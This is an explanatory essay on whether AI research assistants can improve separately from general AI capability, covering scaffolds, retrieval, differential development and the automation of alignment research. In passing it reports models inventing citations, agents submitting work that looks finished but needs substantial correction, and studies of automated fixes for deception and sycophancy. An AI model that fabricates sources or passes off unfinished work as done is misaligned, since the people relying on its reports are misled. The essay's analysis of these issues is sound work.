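# Whether good research assistance can be separated from general intelligence

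## The parts of an AI research tool and the wish to improve it alone

AI research assistants are software that uses a large language model to help people find, read and synthesise literature, plan and run studies, and check results. Elicit, which the organisation Ought built for literature reviews, is one. OpenAI and Google sell others under the name "deep research". Some people who worry about the speed of AI progress would like these assistants to improve without AI models becoming more capable in general. Critics doubt that this is possible, since the skills of a good researcher look a lot like general intelligence. Much of the argument depends on which part of an assistant does which job.

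### One question through a research tool

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay from Ought, shows how a careful researcher might work through a literature, using the example of someone asking whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. The researcher would first pin down which supplements and which benefits the question is about. They would then search for candidate papers and check whether each one addresses the question, covers people similar to the person asking, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. They would discard every study that fails any of these checks and summarise the rest. If no studies were left, they would loosen the question and search again.

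Current research tools work in roughly the same way. The person types a question into the *interface*, which is everything the user sees and clicks. The interface sends it to the *scaffold*, the software that splits the task into steps, calls tools, manages the model's input and determines when the work stops. (Many papers call this a harness.) The scaffold then sends the question to the *underlying model*, the trained language model inside the tool, with a written instruction, or prompt, to turn it into search terms. *Medea*, a paper on an AI agent for discovering therapies, describes this step in detail. A language model extracts the terms, and ordinary code sends them to two academic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, merges the results, and deletes duplicates by comparing titles and document identifiers.

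*Retrieval* means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The *retriever* is the component that ranks documents for a query. Some retrievers match words. BM25, the standard formula for this, scores a paper higher for containing a rare word from the query than a common one. Other retrievers use dense retrieval, which compares vectors, the lists of numbers that a smaller neural network assigns to the query and to each document. With this method, a paper on "haemoglobin response" can rank highly for a question about anaemia even if the two share no words.

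The next part of the tool reads the papers. In Medea's literature module, a language model scores each paper for relevance and study type, and the module passes on a short evidence profile of each one. The underlying model therefore judges whether a trial bears on the question, but the scaffold determines that the model makes this judgement and what happens to the papers that fail.

For the draft, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a compact formula:

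r = f_θ(q, D)

Here q is the question, D is the pool of documents the tool has gathered, r is the report, and f_θ is the underlying model with weights θ (the numbers set by training). The agent in that paper has only three actions. It can search the web, which returns a title, an address and a snippet for each of the top results; it can fetch the full content of a page; and it can stop. It repeats the first two until it has built up D, then writes r. The paper grades a report on whether its statements rest on D, whether it is consistent across sources, and whether it completes the task in q, and counts it as good only if it does well on all three. The formula makes the dispute easier to see, because a better report on iron supplements can come from improving either D or θ while the other stays the same.

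The draft needs citations, which models are known to get wrong. A model may cite a study that does not exist or attribute a finding to the wrong paper. It may also report what its training data suggests instead of what the retrieved trials found. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* calls this kind of invention the most consequential failure in literature synthesis, even though the studies it reviews found that models extract structured data from papers with close to human accuracy. To catch invented references, the scaffold can look up every reference and flag those that match nothing. Finally, if the interface shows each claim beside the passage it came from, the person asking about iron can check in a few seconds whether the trial supports it.

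Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of AI agents, write the whole system as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness. They divide H into six components, and each has a counterpart in the iron example:

- an observation interface, which exposes search results and pages to the model;
- a context manager, which selects what stays in the model's limited input;
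- a control loop, which governs whether the tool searches again or starts writing;
- an action interface, here the search and fetch commands;
- a store for the state of the task, such as the table of screened studies;
- a layer for verification and governance, where the citation check belongs.

In their account, the model supplies language understanding, reasoning and planning. The model is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't determine which documents are available, where the notes go, or how the tool recovers from a failed search.

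### What training changes, and what can change without it

A model's *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. In *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. *Post-training* comes afterwards and can use examples of good answers or *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, although more computing power in pre-training still helps. The report uses "post-training" in a broader sense that includes letting a model use more computing power while it answers,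 which does not change the weights.

*General capability* means how well a model does across many unrelated tasks, including ones nobody built it for. Developers measure it, and narrower abilities too, with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading. A benchmark score applies to the whole system tested, including any scaffold or search engine the model used.

Only one row in the following table involves new weights for the underlying model.

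| Part | Example of a change | What needs training |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Post-training on expert literature reviews | The underlying model |
| Prompt | A clearer instruction for judging risk of bias | Nothing |
| Scaffold | A second round of searching, or a citation check | Nothing |
| Document collection | Full papers in place of abstracts | Nothing |
| Retriever | A switch from word matching to dense retrieval | At most the retriever's own, smaller network |
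| Interface | The source passage beside each claim | Nothing |

*Artificial intelligence's contribution to biomedical literature search* compares the user to a student, the model to a librarian and the data source to a library. In this analogy, giving ChatGPT access to the live web enlarges the library without changing the librarian. The table leaves out another change, which is that a tool's maker can replace the underlying model with a newer one from another company. The maker doesn't have to train anything, but the improvement is then a by-product of general progress.

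### What the tools can do in late 2026

AI research tools can already do routine work on more papers than most people would read by hand. Elicit, for example, can screen and extract data from up to 500 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Beyond search*. *SciExplore* (July 2026) tested AI systems on harder literature tasks, including finding papers from ambiguous descriptions, filling in missing references and assembling structured knowledge from several sources. Most systems scored below 20%. Deep research agents beat both plain language models and models with retrieval on every type of task, but the best agent, OpenAI Deep Research, scored only 49% overall, and Google's equivalent scored 39%.

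The most detailed figures on running research, rather than reading it, come from inside OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In a November report under the same main title, OpenAI said its agents succeeded unaided at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's article on the November report,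 *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weak points. Agents also sometimes hand in work that looks finished but needs substantial correction.

### Differential capability development

People wanted to advance some technologies ahead of others before language models existed. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technological development*, an essay on the idea, quotes his example of nanotechnology, where defences should be in place before many independent powers have offensive capabilities. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later applied similar thinking to AI. They wanted AI safety work to outpace capability work, as *Differential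 intellectual progress* recounts.

*Differential capability development* applies the idea within AI, by advancing chosen useful abilities relative to general or dangerous ones. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note on how such a project might work, the research organisation Forethought proposes encouraging AI for forecasting, policy analysis and ethical deliberation, permitting broadly beneficial uses such as cancer screening, and limiting abilities that carry major risks. Forethought is most worried about the ability to do AI research and development, because progress is likely to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that work. Research assistance falls on both sides of this division, since a tool that reads papers and plans studies could serve a policy analyst or an engineer training the next model.

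Ought argued that people who fear fast AI progress still have a reason to want some AI tools to get better, because progress favours the wrong tasks. Training works best where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in holding people's attention or persuading them in short conversations. It works worst where the outcome arrives decades later or never. Ought put long-range forecasting, AI policy and research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) in that group. If general capability is going to rise quickly anyway, people will need help with these tasks to cope with it.

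Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that when AI improves quickly, a few months can separate very different levels of capability, so even a small speed-up might bring a protective ability into use before the danger it is meant to counter. A scaffold that the next generation of models makes obsolete could still be worth building if it helps during a critical period. A group can generally build such a tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful application may require wide agreement. To speed up chosen applications, they suggest curated datasets, benchmarks, scaffolding, better interfaces and a larger share of computing power. They exclude learning algorithms, and in most cases model architectures, as too general to speed up one application in particular. They also grant that optimising for one task can improve performance on others.

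Supporters of this programme have considered that it might backfire. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats automated negotiation as peripheral to core AI progress, so building it should barely affect the overall pace. Automating research is different because success in one field may spill over into others. If it makes powerful AI arrive sooner, Forethought would count that as a drawback and weigh it against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

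Concern about the pace also comes from inside AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning on the same September weekend as the company's research intern announcement. Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### The objection and the reply

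Critics of the whole plan object that there is no research-specific ability for a developer to improve. Synthesising conflicting trials takes reasoning, designing a new trial takes planning, and finding its flaws takes the same kind of checking that finds a bug in a program or a gap in a contract. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for people who work on AI safety, lists reasoning, planning and research itself among the general capabilities of AI. On this view, a developer who pays to make a model much better at research also pays to make it a better general model.

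Defenders reply that much of what makes a research tool useful lies outside the model's weights. A better retriever finds the iron trial that the old one missed. A better scaffold checks every citation or reruns a search that was too narrow, and a better interface lets a doctor catch a misread dosage before acting on it. Each of these changes improves the research but leaves the weights the same, so someone who uses the model on its own for an unrelated task gets no better answers than before.

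## Four things that "separable" can mean

A defender who points to a better retriever and a critic who points to the general skills behind research may not disagree. The defender is talking about the parts of one current tool, and the critic is talking about the kinds of skill a model can have. People who worry about the pace of AI progress usually care instead about what the next model can do and how soon it arrives. "Separable" covers all of these, and people often take evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

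Let P(M, S, R, H) be a system's score on a fixed set of research tasks. M is the underlying model, S is the scaffold (including the prompts and the interface), R is retrieval (the retriever and its documents) and H is the human user (not the harness, as in Guo et al.). Let G(M, S, R, H) be the same system's score on unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract or planning a delivery route. G(M) is the model's score on those unrelated tasks on its own, with a plain prompt and no retrieval or expert help.

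*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, already defines capability relative to what a model has to work with. Its "causal capability" on a task is the probability of success when the experimenter fixes the state of the task's prerequisites. The experimenter can supply nothing, correct answers to the earlier steps, or wrong ones, and the same model gets a different score in each case. In the iron example, a model might summarise trials badly when it has to find them itself but well when someone gives it the right ones.

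### The four claims

| Claim | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | A system can be excellent at research tasks and ordinary elsewhere | Some system has a high P and an ordinary G |
| Parts | Research performance can rise while the weights stay fixed | P(M, S′, R′, H) > P(M, S, R, H) |
| Development | The gain stays in the tool and does not reach the next general model | G(N′) = G(N) |
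| Effects | The tool does not speed up AI research itself | P does not rise when the tasks come from AI research and H is an AI developer |

S′ and R′ are the improved scaffold and retrieval. N is the next general model its developer would train without taking anything from the improved tool. N′ is the model the same developer would train with the same computing power, using whatever techniques and usage data it takes from the tool.

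The parts claim is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can freeze the weights, swap the retriever and rerun the same tasks. The development claim is much harder to test, because it compares two models and a developer normally trains only one of them. The evidence therefore has to come from tracing what went into training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an agent acts and sees the result, the feedback mostly reaches the model as text in its input. It reaches the weights only if someone uses records of the agent's runs for further training.

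The effects claim can fail even if nothing from the tool enters training, because an engineer who reads papers twice as fast may finish the next model sooner. The condition in the table is stricter than necessary, since a rise in P would not speed up AI research if computing power were the bottleneck. The effects claim is also independent of the skills claim. A system that was excellent at machine-learning research and very bad at everything else would confirm the skills claim but be close to the worst case for the effects claim.

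### The differential ratio

For any improvement, the *differential ratio* is the gain on research tasks divided by the gain on unrelated tasks:

differential ratio = ΔP / ΔG

Both gains have to be in the same units. A ratio near 1 means that the improvement is general and research benefits only as part of it, while a high ratio means that most of the benefit goes to research.

The ratio depends on which system takes the unrelated tasks. If the weights are fixed and the experimenter tests the bare model, ΔG is zero by construction and the ratio is infinite, however general the new scaffold is. Running the unrelated tasks with the new scaffold attached gives a more useful number. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gains. Improvements of 50 and 10 points have the same ratio as improvements of 5 and 1, but the first pair adds ten times as much general capability, so anyone worried about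 general capability should also look at ΔG.

Here is an example with scores out of 100, all invented. A small company sells a tool for reviewing medical trials. The company writes a new scaffold that makes the model check every sentence of its draft against the source passage and redo any that fail. It then sells its records of corrected drafts to the model's developer, which trains the next model on them.

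| System (all scores invented) | Research tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, old scaffold | 40 | 50 |
| Current model, new scaffold | 60 | 52 |
| Next model trained without the records, old scaffold | 46 | 56 |
| Next model trained with the records, old scaffold | 62 | 64 |

The new scaffold adds 20 points on research tasks and 2 on unrelated ones, a ratio of 10. The weights are the same before and after, so the parts claim holds. The development claim fails, because training the next model on the records adds 8 points on unrelated tasks as well as 16 on research tasks, a ratio of only 2. The next model learned to check its drafts, and it does this with contracts too. A customer who measured the tool on release day would have found the ratio of 10 but could not have predicted the later one. The development claim would also have held if the company had kept its records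 private and the developer had not copied the checking step.

### Chess programs, calculators and catalogues

A chess program illustrates the skills claim, since it can beat any human at chess and do nothing else. Such narrowness can come from a system's training data rather than its design, as with Othello-GPT, which Van Duijn and colleagues describe. Researchers trained this small network, which is of the same type as today's language models, only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they edited that internal board, the predicted moves changed to match.

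Critics can answer that research is unlike a board game. A chess position contains everything needed to choose a move, while judging an iron trial takes language, medicine, statistics and some sense of how studies go wrong. Programs that predict protein structure are a better scientific test of the skills claim than chess programs. But a narrow program doesn't prove the development claim, because the method used to train it may also work on other tasks.

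A pocket calculator fits the parts claim because it immediately improves a person's arithmetic without changing their brain. Even a pencil does this. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a person following the same rules can multiply reliably with a pencil and fail without one. The calculator also shows a weakness in the differential ratio. The ratio is enormous if the unrelated tasks are translation and singing, but much smaller if they include accounting and physics, which use a lot of arithmetic. Web search raises the same problem for AI tools because so many tasks involve looking something up.

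*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for an experiment with college students, describes the worry that, over time, calculators hinder arithmetic and search engines weaken memory because people get less practice. This would be a human counterpart to a failure of the development claim, except that the person's mind would get worse, whereas critics of AI research tools expect the underlying model to get better.

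A library catalogue contains directions to facts about iron, not the facts themselves. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) measured how much such directions help a model with fixed weights. If a store has N pages in random order, a reader opens (N + 1)/2 of them on average to find the right one. With a tree index whose nodes each have b branches, the reader needs at most about log_b N + 1 steps. Mainen asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to find the value paired with a given key among 500 entries, ten to a page. The model opened a median of 21 pages without an index and 1 page with one.

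Accuracy was 94% in both cases, so at this size the index saved work without improving the answers. The saving grows quickly with the number of entries. With 2,000 entries, a search took about 914,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) without the index and 6,000 with it. A difference like that determines which questions an agent with a fixed token budget can answer. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy at 500 entries fell to 58%, which is good evidence that the model relied on it.

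Mainen also tried sorted pages with no index. With 500 entries, GPT-4o-mini still needed 21 page reads. The stronger GPT-5.4 needed only 5, because it could keep halving the range where the entry might be. Both models needed 1 with the index, so the index saved the weaker model 20 page reads and the stronger one 4. P therefore doesn't divide neatly into a share due to the model and a share due to retrieval, because the value of a part depends on what the model can already do without it.

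The model also has to use the catalogue. With a two-level index over 200 encyclopedia entries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 27%, and in most trials it never opened a page of entries. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the topics and answering from its training, since the same kind of index worked well on random strings and plain numbers. But a one-level index still worked on the encyclopedia at that size, so familiarity can't fully explain the failure. Because these results come from a lookup task with one right answer, controlled experiments that change the retriever on real questions are a better guide to how much research tools gain.

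### Otto's notebook

Since *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), philosophers have argued about whether a person with a notebook has become more capable. The same question applies to a model with a library. The paper compares two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

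Their general principle is that a process in the outside world is part of thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened in the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris. Players can rotate a falling piece with a button in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, or mentally in about 1,000, and they often press the button to find out whether the piece will fit. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical from the skin inwards but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street, so he walks to 51st Street. In the notation above, M is the same, but R and the result are different.

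Clark and Chalmers don't count every handy object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can get at its contents easily and trusts them automatically. They add, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people.

Clark and Chalmers consider an objection they call the Naked Mind, which holds that real cognition is the set of abilities a person can bring to any task in any surroundings, and that a calculator is too easily removed to count. They accept that this portable set is interesting in its own right, but they argue that reliability is what matters, so a calculator that is always there when its owner needs it belongs to the set. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* discusses the extended mind alongside a rival position,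 "embedded" cognition, whose supporters agree that surroundings shape thinking but deny that tools are literally parts of the mind.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman's account of written lists fits the embedded view. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, explains that a list changes the task from recalling items to looking them up and recognising them. On this account, Otto's task becomes easier without his memory improving.

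Much of this dispute is about what Otto believes, but a research tool can be useful however that question is answered. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's argument about processing, as with a calculator clipped to its owner, from their more contentious argument about beliefs. Only the processing argument matters for measuring P. To test whether a model answers better with a database attached, an experimenter doesn't need to decide whether the model believes what is in the database.

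Clark has since helped to connect a language model to a library of his own work. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a searchable database of 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, built for use with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An app found the passages closest in meaning to each question and added them to the prompt. The model's weights did not change, and the same database worked with newer models. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system was not an extended mind.

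They had two doubts. First, the library might be redundant, because the model answered some questions reasonably without it when told to impersonate Clark. They largely set this doubt aside, partly because the retrieved passages made a difference. When asked about a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem, the model linked it to predictive processing, a theory of the brain central to Clark's work, only when it had the library. Second, Otto decides to open his notebook, while here the app did the looking up and the model only received the passages. This doubt is weaker for current deep research agents, which choose their own searches.

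Unlike Otto, who doesn't fact-check his notebook, a careful researcher has to check what a language model writes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense. For P, this means that H's skill and patience still matter even when the tool is very good.

People who measure AI have a similar disagreement. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% of the general ability of a well-educated adult, and at zero for storing long-term memories. They regard retrieval as a workaround that can hide a weak memory and give a false impression of generality. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues switched off external tools for the memory test, which made a score of zero unsurprising.

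G(M) is the better guide to what the model will bring to a new tool or task, while P(M, S, R, H) is the better guide to what people can do with the present tool. So adding a library makes the system more capable but leaves the model itself as capable as it was. Clark and Chalmers could accept the test behind this answer, since they point out that competence drops when someone removes the external part.

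Defenders should not rely too heavily on that answer. If nearly everyone uses a model with web search, a better search engine improves what people can do across many kinds of tasks. Someone worried about misuse won't be much reassured that the weights stayed the same. Scaffolds can also supply abilities that the bare model lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably once explicit steps for reasoning and verification were added.

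### Where critics and defenders can both be right

Critics who think there is no research-specific ability to improve deny the skills claim. They expect any change to M that raises P a lot to raise G as well. Hendrycks and colleagues' account of intelligence fits this view, since it counts planning and induction among the components of general intelligence and treats the components as deeply interdependent. Defenders who point to retrievers, citation checks and interfaces assert the parts claim. They hold M fixed and expect P to rise when S or R improves. Both groups can be right. It may be impossible to train a model that is superb at synthesising trials but mediocre at analysing contracts, and a citation check may still remove most of a tool's invented references.

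The two sides disagree about the development claim, and the skills claim affects how much that disagreement matters. If critics are right about skills, any large research gain that gets into the weights will also bring general gains. If they are wrong, a developer could train research skill into the next model and leave G roughly unchanged. In the invented example, defenders are right about the tool, but critics are right about the next model.

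Which of these claims a defender of separability needs depends on their goal. A librarian who wants better literature reviews needs only the parts claim. Forethought is most worried about AI that does AI research, so its version of differential development depends heavily on the effects claim. Someone who wants better research tools without speeding up general AI progress needs both the development claim and the effects claim. An experiment on a model with fixed weights can't establish either of those two.

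## The objection: research skills are general skills

Critics who say that a better research assistant is simply a better general model rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good research assistance needs synthesis, judgement, planning and error-checking.
2. These skills are not specific to research.
3. Whatever improves these skills in an AI system improves the system generally.
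4. Therefore nobody can advance research assistance on its own.

The objection sounds plausible in the abstract. Working through one literature review makes it easier to see how much of the work depends on general skills and how much consists of steps that someone can write down once and reuse.

### A review of caffeine and longevity

Ought's *Elicit*, a progress report and plan from spring 2022, describes a researcher who asks how caffeine affects longevity. The version of Elicit that Ought hoped to build would write a review process for that question. The researcher could then change the query, the collection of papers or the thresholds, or add steps.

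| Step | What a fixed procedure can carry | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 1,000 papers most likely to bear on caffeine and longevity, even indirectly | The ranking | Choosing the query |
| Keep papers published after 2015 | All of it | Nothing, once someone has chosen the year |
| Read titles and abstracts to find the most relevant randomised trials on longevity | Spotting trials that describe themselves as randomised | Deciding whether a trial on caffeine and blood pressure is relevant |
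| Keep studies with at least 100 participants | The comparison with 100 | Reading the number from an abstract that mentions, say, "62 couples" |
| Keep studies of humans | Nearly all of it | A few unclear abstracts |

Ordinary software can filter by date without a language model. Finding the sample size requires only a little reading, and Elicit was already extracting details such as the study population and outcome from abstracts in 2022.

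The table omits the hardest step, which is deciding what the steps should be. Nobody can realistically make thousands of people drink coffee, or give it up, for forty years, so most of the evidence on caffeine and lifespan comes from studies that follow people who chose for themselves. A tool that carried out all five steps perfectly would exclude most of that evidence when it filtered for randomised trials, and might return a handful of short trials about something else. A researcher who knew the field would remove the filter, or at least notice that there were suspiciously few results. Ought's design lets the researcher edit the process, but then the researcher is doing the planning.

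### The four skills

*Synthesis* means combining findings from several sources into an answer that none of them gives alone. A lot of it is written procedure. Ought shows how a tool could break down a vague question about a paper, such as "What was the effect?". The tool would list the populations studied, then the interventions tested on each population, then the outcomes measured for each pair, and finally the size and statistical significance of each effect. Statisticians also have a standard formula for pooling results across studies:

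pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with w = 1/SE²

Here y is the effect a study found and SE is its standard error, which measures how uncertain the finding is. Suppose one study finds a death rate 10% lower among coffee drinkers, with a standard error of 5 points, and another finds it 2% higher, with a standard error of 10. The first study gets four times the weight, and the pooled estimate is 7.6% lower.

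A spreadsheet can combine the results of the two studies, but it can't tell whether they should be combined. People who fall ill may give up coffee, which makes the remaining drinkers look healthier than they would otherwise. Knowing about this problem is domain knowledge, but working out whether it explains the disagreement between these two studies takes more than that knowledge and a formula. One reader asked Ought for something harder, an estimate of a drug's effect on lifespan based on the biological pathways it acts on, for cases with no direct studies. Ought thought that breaking the problem into parts was promising, but warned about confounders (outside factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome).

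*Judgement* means deciding what to believe or do when no rule settles the matter. Researchers often use "taste" to mean judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. In a literature review, checklists can help with some of these decisions. A typical risk-of-bias checklist covers whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, whether participants knew which group they were in, and how many dropped out. Another of Ought's readers recommended a machine-readable coding system that already lists hundreds of types of bias. Filling in the checklist takes some domain knowledge, such as the fact that regular coffee drinkers can often tell when they have had decaf. It still takes judgement to decide how much a flaw matters for the question at hand, and whether the question was worth asking.

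*Planning* means choosing steps that lead to a goal and changing them when they stop working. A review protocol is a ready-made plan, so a person or program can follow it without doing much planning. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview, Filan asked how far this approach could go. Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent AI, argued that an AI doing research wouldn't need long-run goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a finished paper, and join the tasks together with a general recipe. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without the big picture in mind. Leike agreed, but said that the prompt could contain the broader goals and that humans could judge whether each suggested direction looked good. His proposal therefore shifts some of the long-run planning from the model to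 the people who write the recipe and the prompt.

*Error-checking* means finding and correcting mistakes in a piece of work. Procedures work well for errors that someone has anticipated. Software can look up every citation or recalculate every total. Ought also planned to use "verifier" models to check, for example, whether an abstract supports its summary and whether the tool has extracted the right dose, on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Domain knowledge catches other errors, such as a daily dose of 400 grams of caffeine where the correct unit must be milligrams. The remaining part of error-checking is noticing kinds of mistake that no one has anticipated. The filter for randomised trials is one example, since every step after it runs without a fault.

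Beyond knowledge and procedures, all four skills require a similar ability to notice when a case doesn't fit the procedure and work out what to do instead. This supports the critics' argument, because noticing a bad fit is as useful in law or engineering as in medicine. It also limits their argument to a smaller part of research than the words "synthesis" and "planning" suggest.

### How much help needs all four

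A research assistant doesn't need these skills if the researcher supplies them. But the work left to the researcher limits how much the assistant can speed up research. If a tool automates a share *a* of the work, and the automated part takes no time, the researcher becomes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. In Filan's interview, Leike gave this as his reason for wanting to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research.

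By 2026 Leike worked at the AI company Anthropic and had a less demanding fallback, in which humans keep making the decisions that depend on taste. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that these decisions take up a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research. If the fraction were 5%, humans could make all of them and still work up to 20 times as fast.

Trying many things can also make up for weak judgement. Leike suggests letting models pursue lots of ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones several times. This works best when progress is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and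 sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The automated researchers proposed training methods and data, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability. However, people had already decided which failures mattered and how to score them.

The time spent on a decision is also a poor measure of how much it matters, because one bad choice of direction can waste months of well-executed work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing between directions. He thinks AI is rapidly automating technical execution but is unlikely to replace human judgement in these other tasks within 18 months. A reader commenting on Leike's post adds that judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. A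 model that writes research code makes dozens of small judgement calls about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to point out. A human who wanted to keep all the judgement would have to check almost everything.

The premise that research assistance needs all four skills is therefore true of an assistant that runs a project by itself for weeks, but not of one that only finds papers and formats references. For assistants between these two, whether the premise holds depends on how much of the judgement the researcher is willing and able to keep.

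### Whether the skills are specific to research

Ought's own plans support the critics, because they suggest that the company also saw research skills as general. In 2022 it expected Elicit to begin with literature reviews, move on to other research, and from 2025 onwards help with any task that involves evidence, arguments, plans and decisions. The building blocks, such as search, summary and classification, would be much the same throughout.

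But the word "judgement" may cover many separate abilities. Excellent wine tasters and radiologists both make fine distinctions that they struggle to explain, but neither could do the other's job. If research judgement is like this, it consists mostly of experience in a particular field, and a model could gain it without getting better at anything else.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one narrow kind of research judgement. Experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised scores in which the researchers had strong confidence. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between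 the proposals, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 50%, which is chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. These results fit the idea that judging safety proposals is partly a separate skill. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too large to rank the models, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less likely to be due to luck.

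Some of that gap may have little to do with judgement. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. When both answered the same question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, which a better instruction might fix. Fable 5 also scored only 48% when it did little reasoning before answering, so a general ability to think a problem through may matter too.

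Critics can accept all this and say that the general skill is learning. A good scientist who moves to a new field has poor taste at first but acquires it within a few years from a modest number of examples. On this view, an AI that picked up research taste as efficiently would also pick up taste in law and business. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt and Stastny consider whether AI would need to learn from limited data as well as top human experts do before people could hand safety research over to it. Such an AI might quickly become superhuman in many fields, because it could apply the same ability to far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. They tentatively guess that AI won't need to learn that efficiently, partly because more data can make up for slower learning.

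A developer can also teach a model taste in one field with many expert examples, though this is slow. The premise is therefore more convincing for an AI that has to handle unfamiliar fields than for one that specialises in medical reviews.

### Whether improvements carry over

TASTE is evidence against the idea that research judgement comes automatically with general capability. But the critics' third premise is the reverse claim, that better research skills lead to better general skills. A model that is strong in general but weak at judging proposals doesn't refute that premise, just as a strong athlete who can't swim doesn't show that swimming does nothing for fitness.

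Gains in research skill could carry over in two ways. The same weights could do better on other tasks, or another developer could use the same method to train or prompt a model for something else.

Some people who work on AI safety worry about plans to speed up the abilities that alignment research needs. They argue that AI is bad at alignment research largely because it reasons poorly about messy conceptual questions and is unreliable when nobody can check the answer. The same weaknesses hold back its work on AI development, they say, so fixing them would speed up both. One of their examples is the instruction "let's think step by step", which seemed only to draw out reasoning that models could already do, but worked on many kinds of problems and helped inspire the training of reasoning models. They also cite cases in which training on logic problems improved scores on unrelated mathematics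 tests.

These critics grant that philosophy is probably more useful for alignment than for automating AI development, but they doubt that anyone could train a model to be good at philosophy without improving its conceptual reasoning in general. Even if a prompting technique helped only with philosophy, other people might adapt it for research that advances AI.

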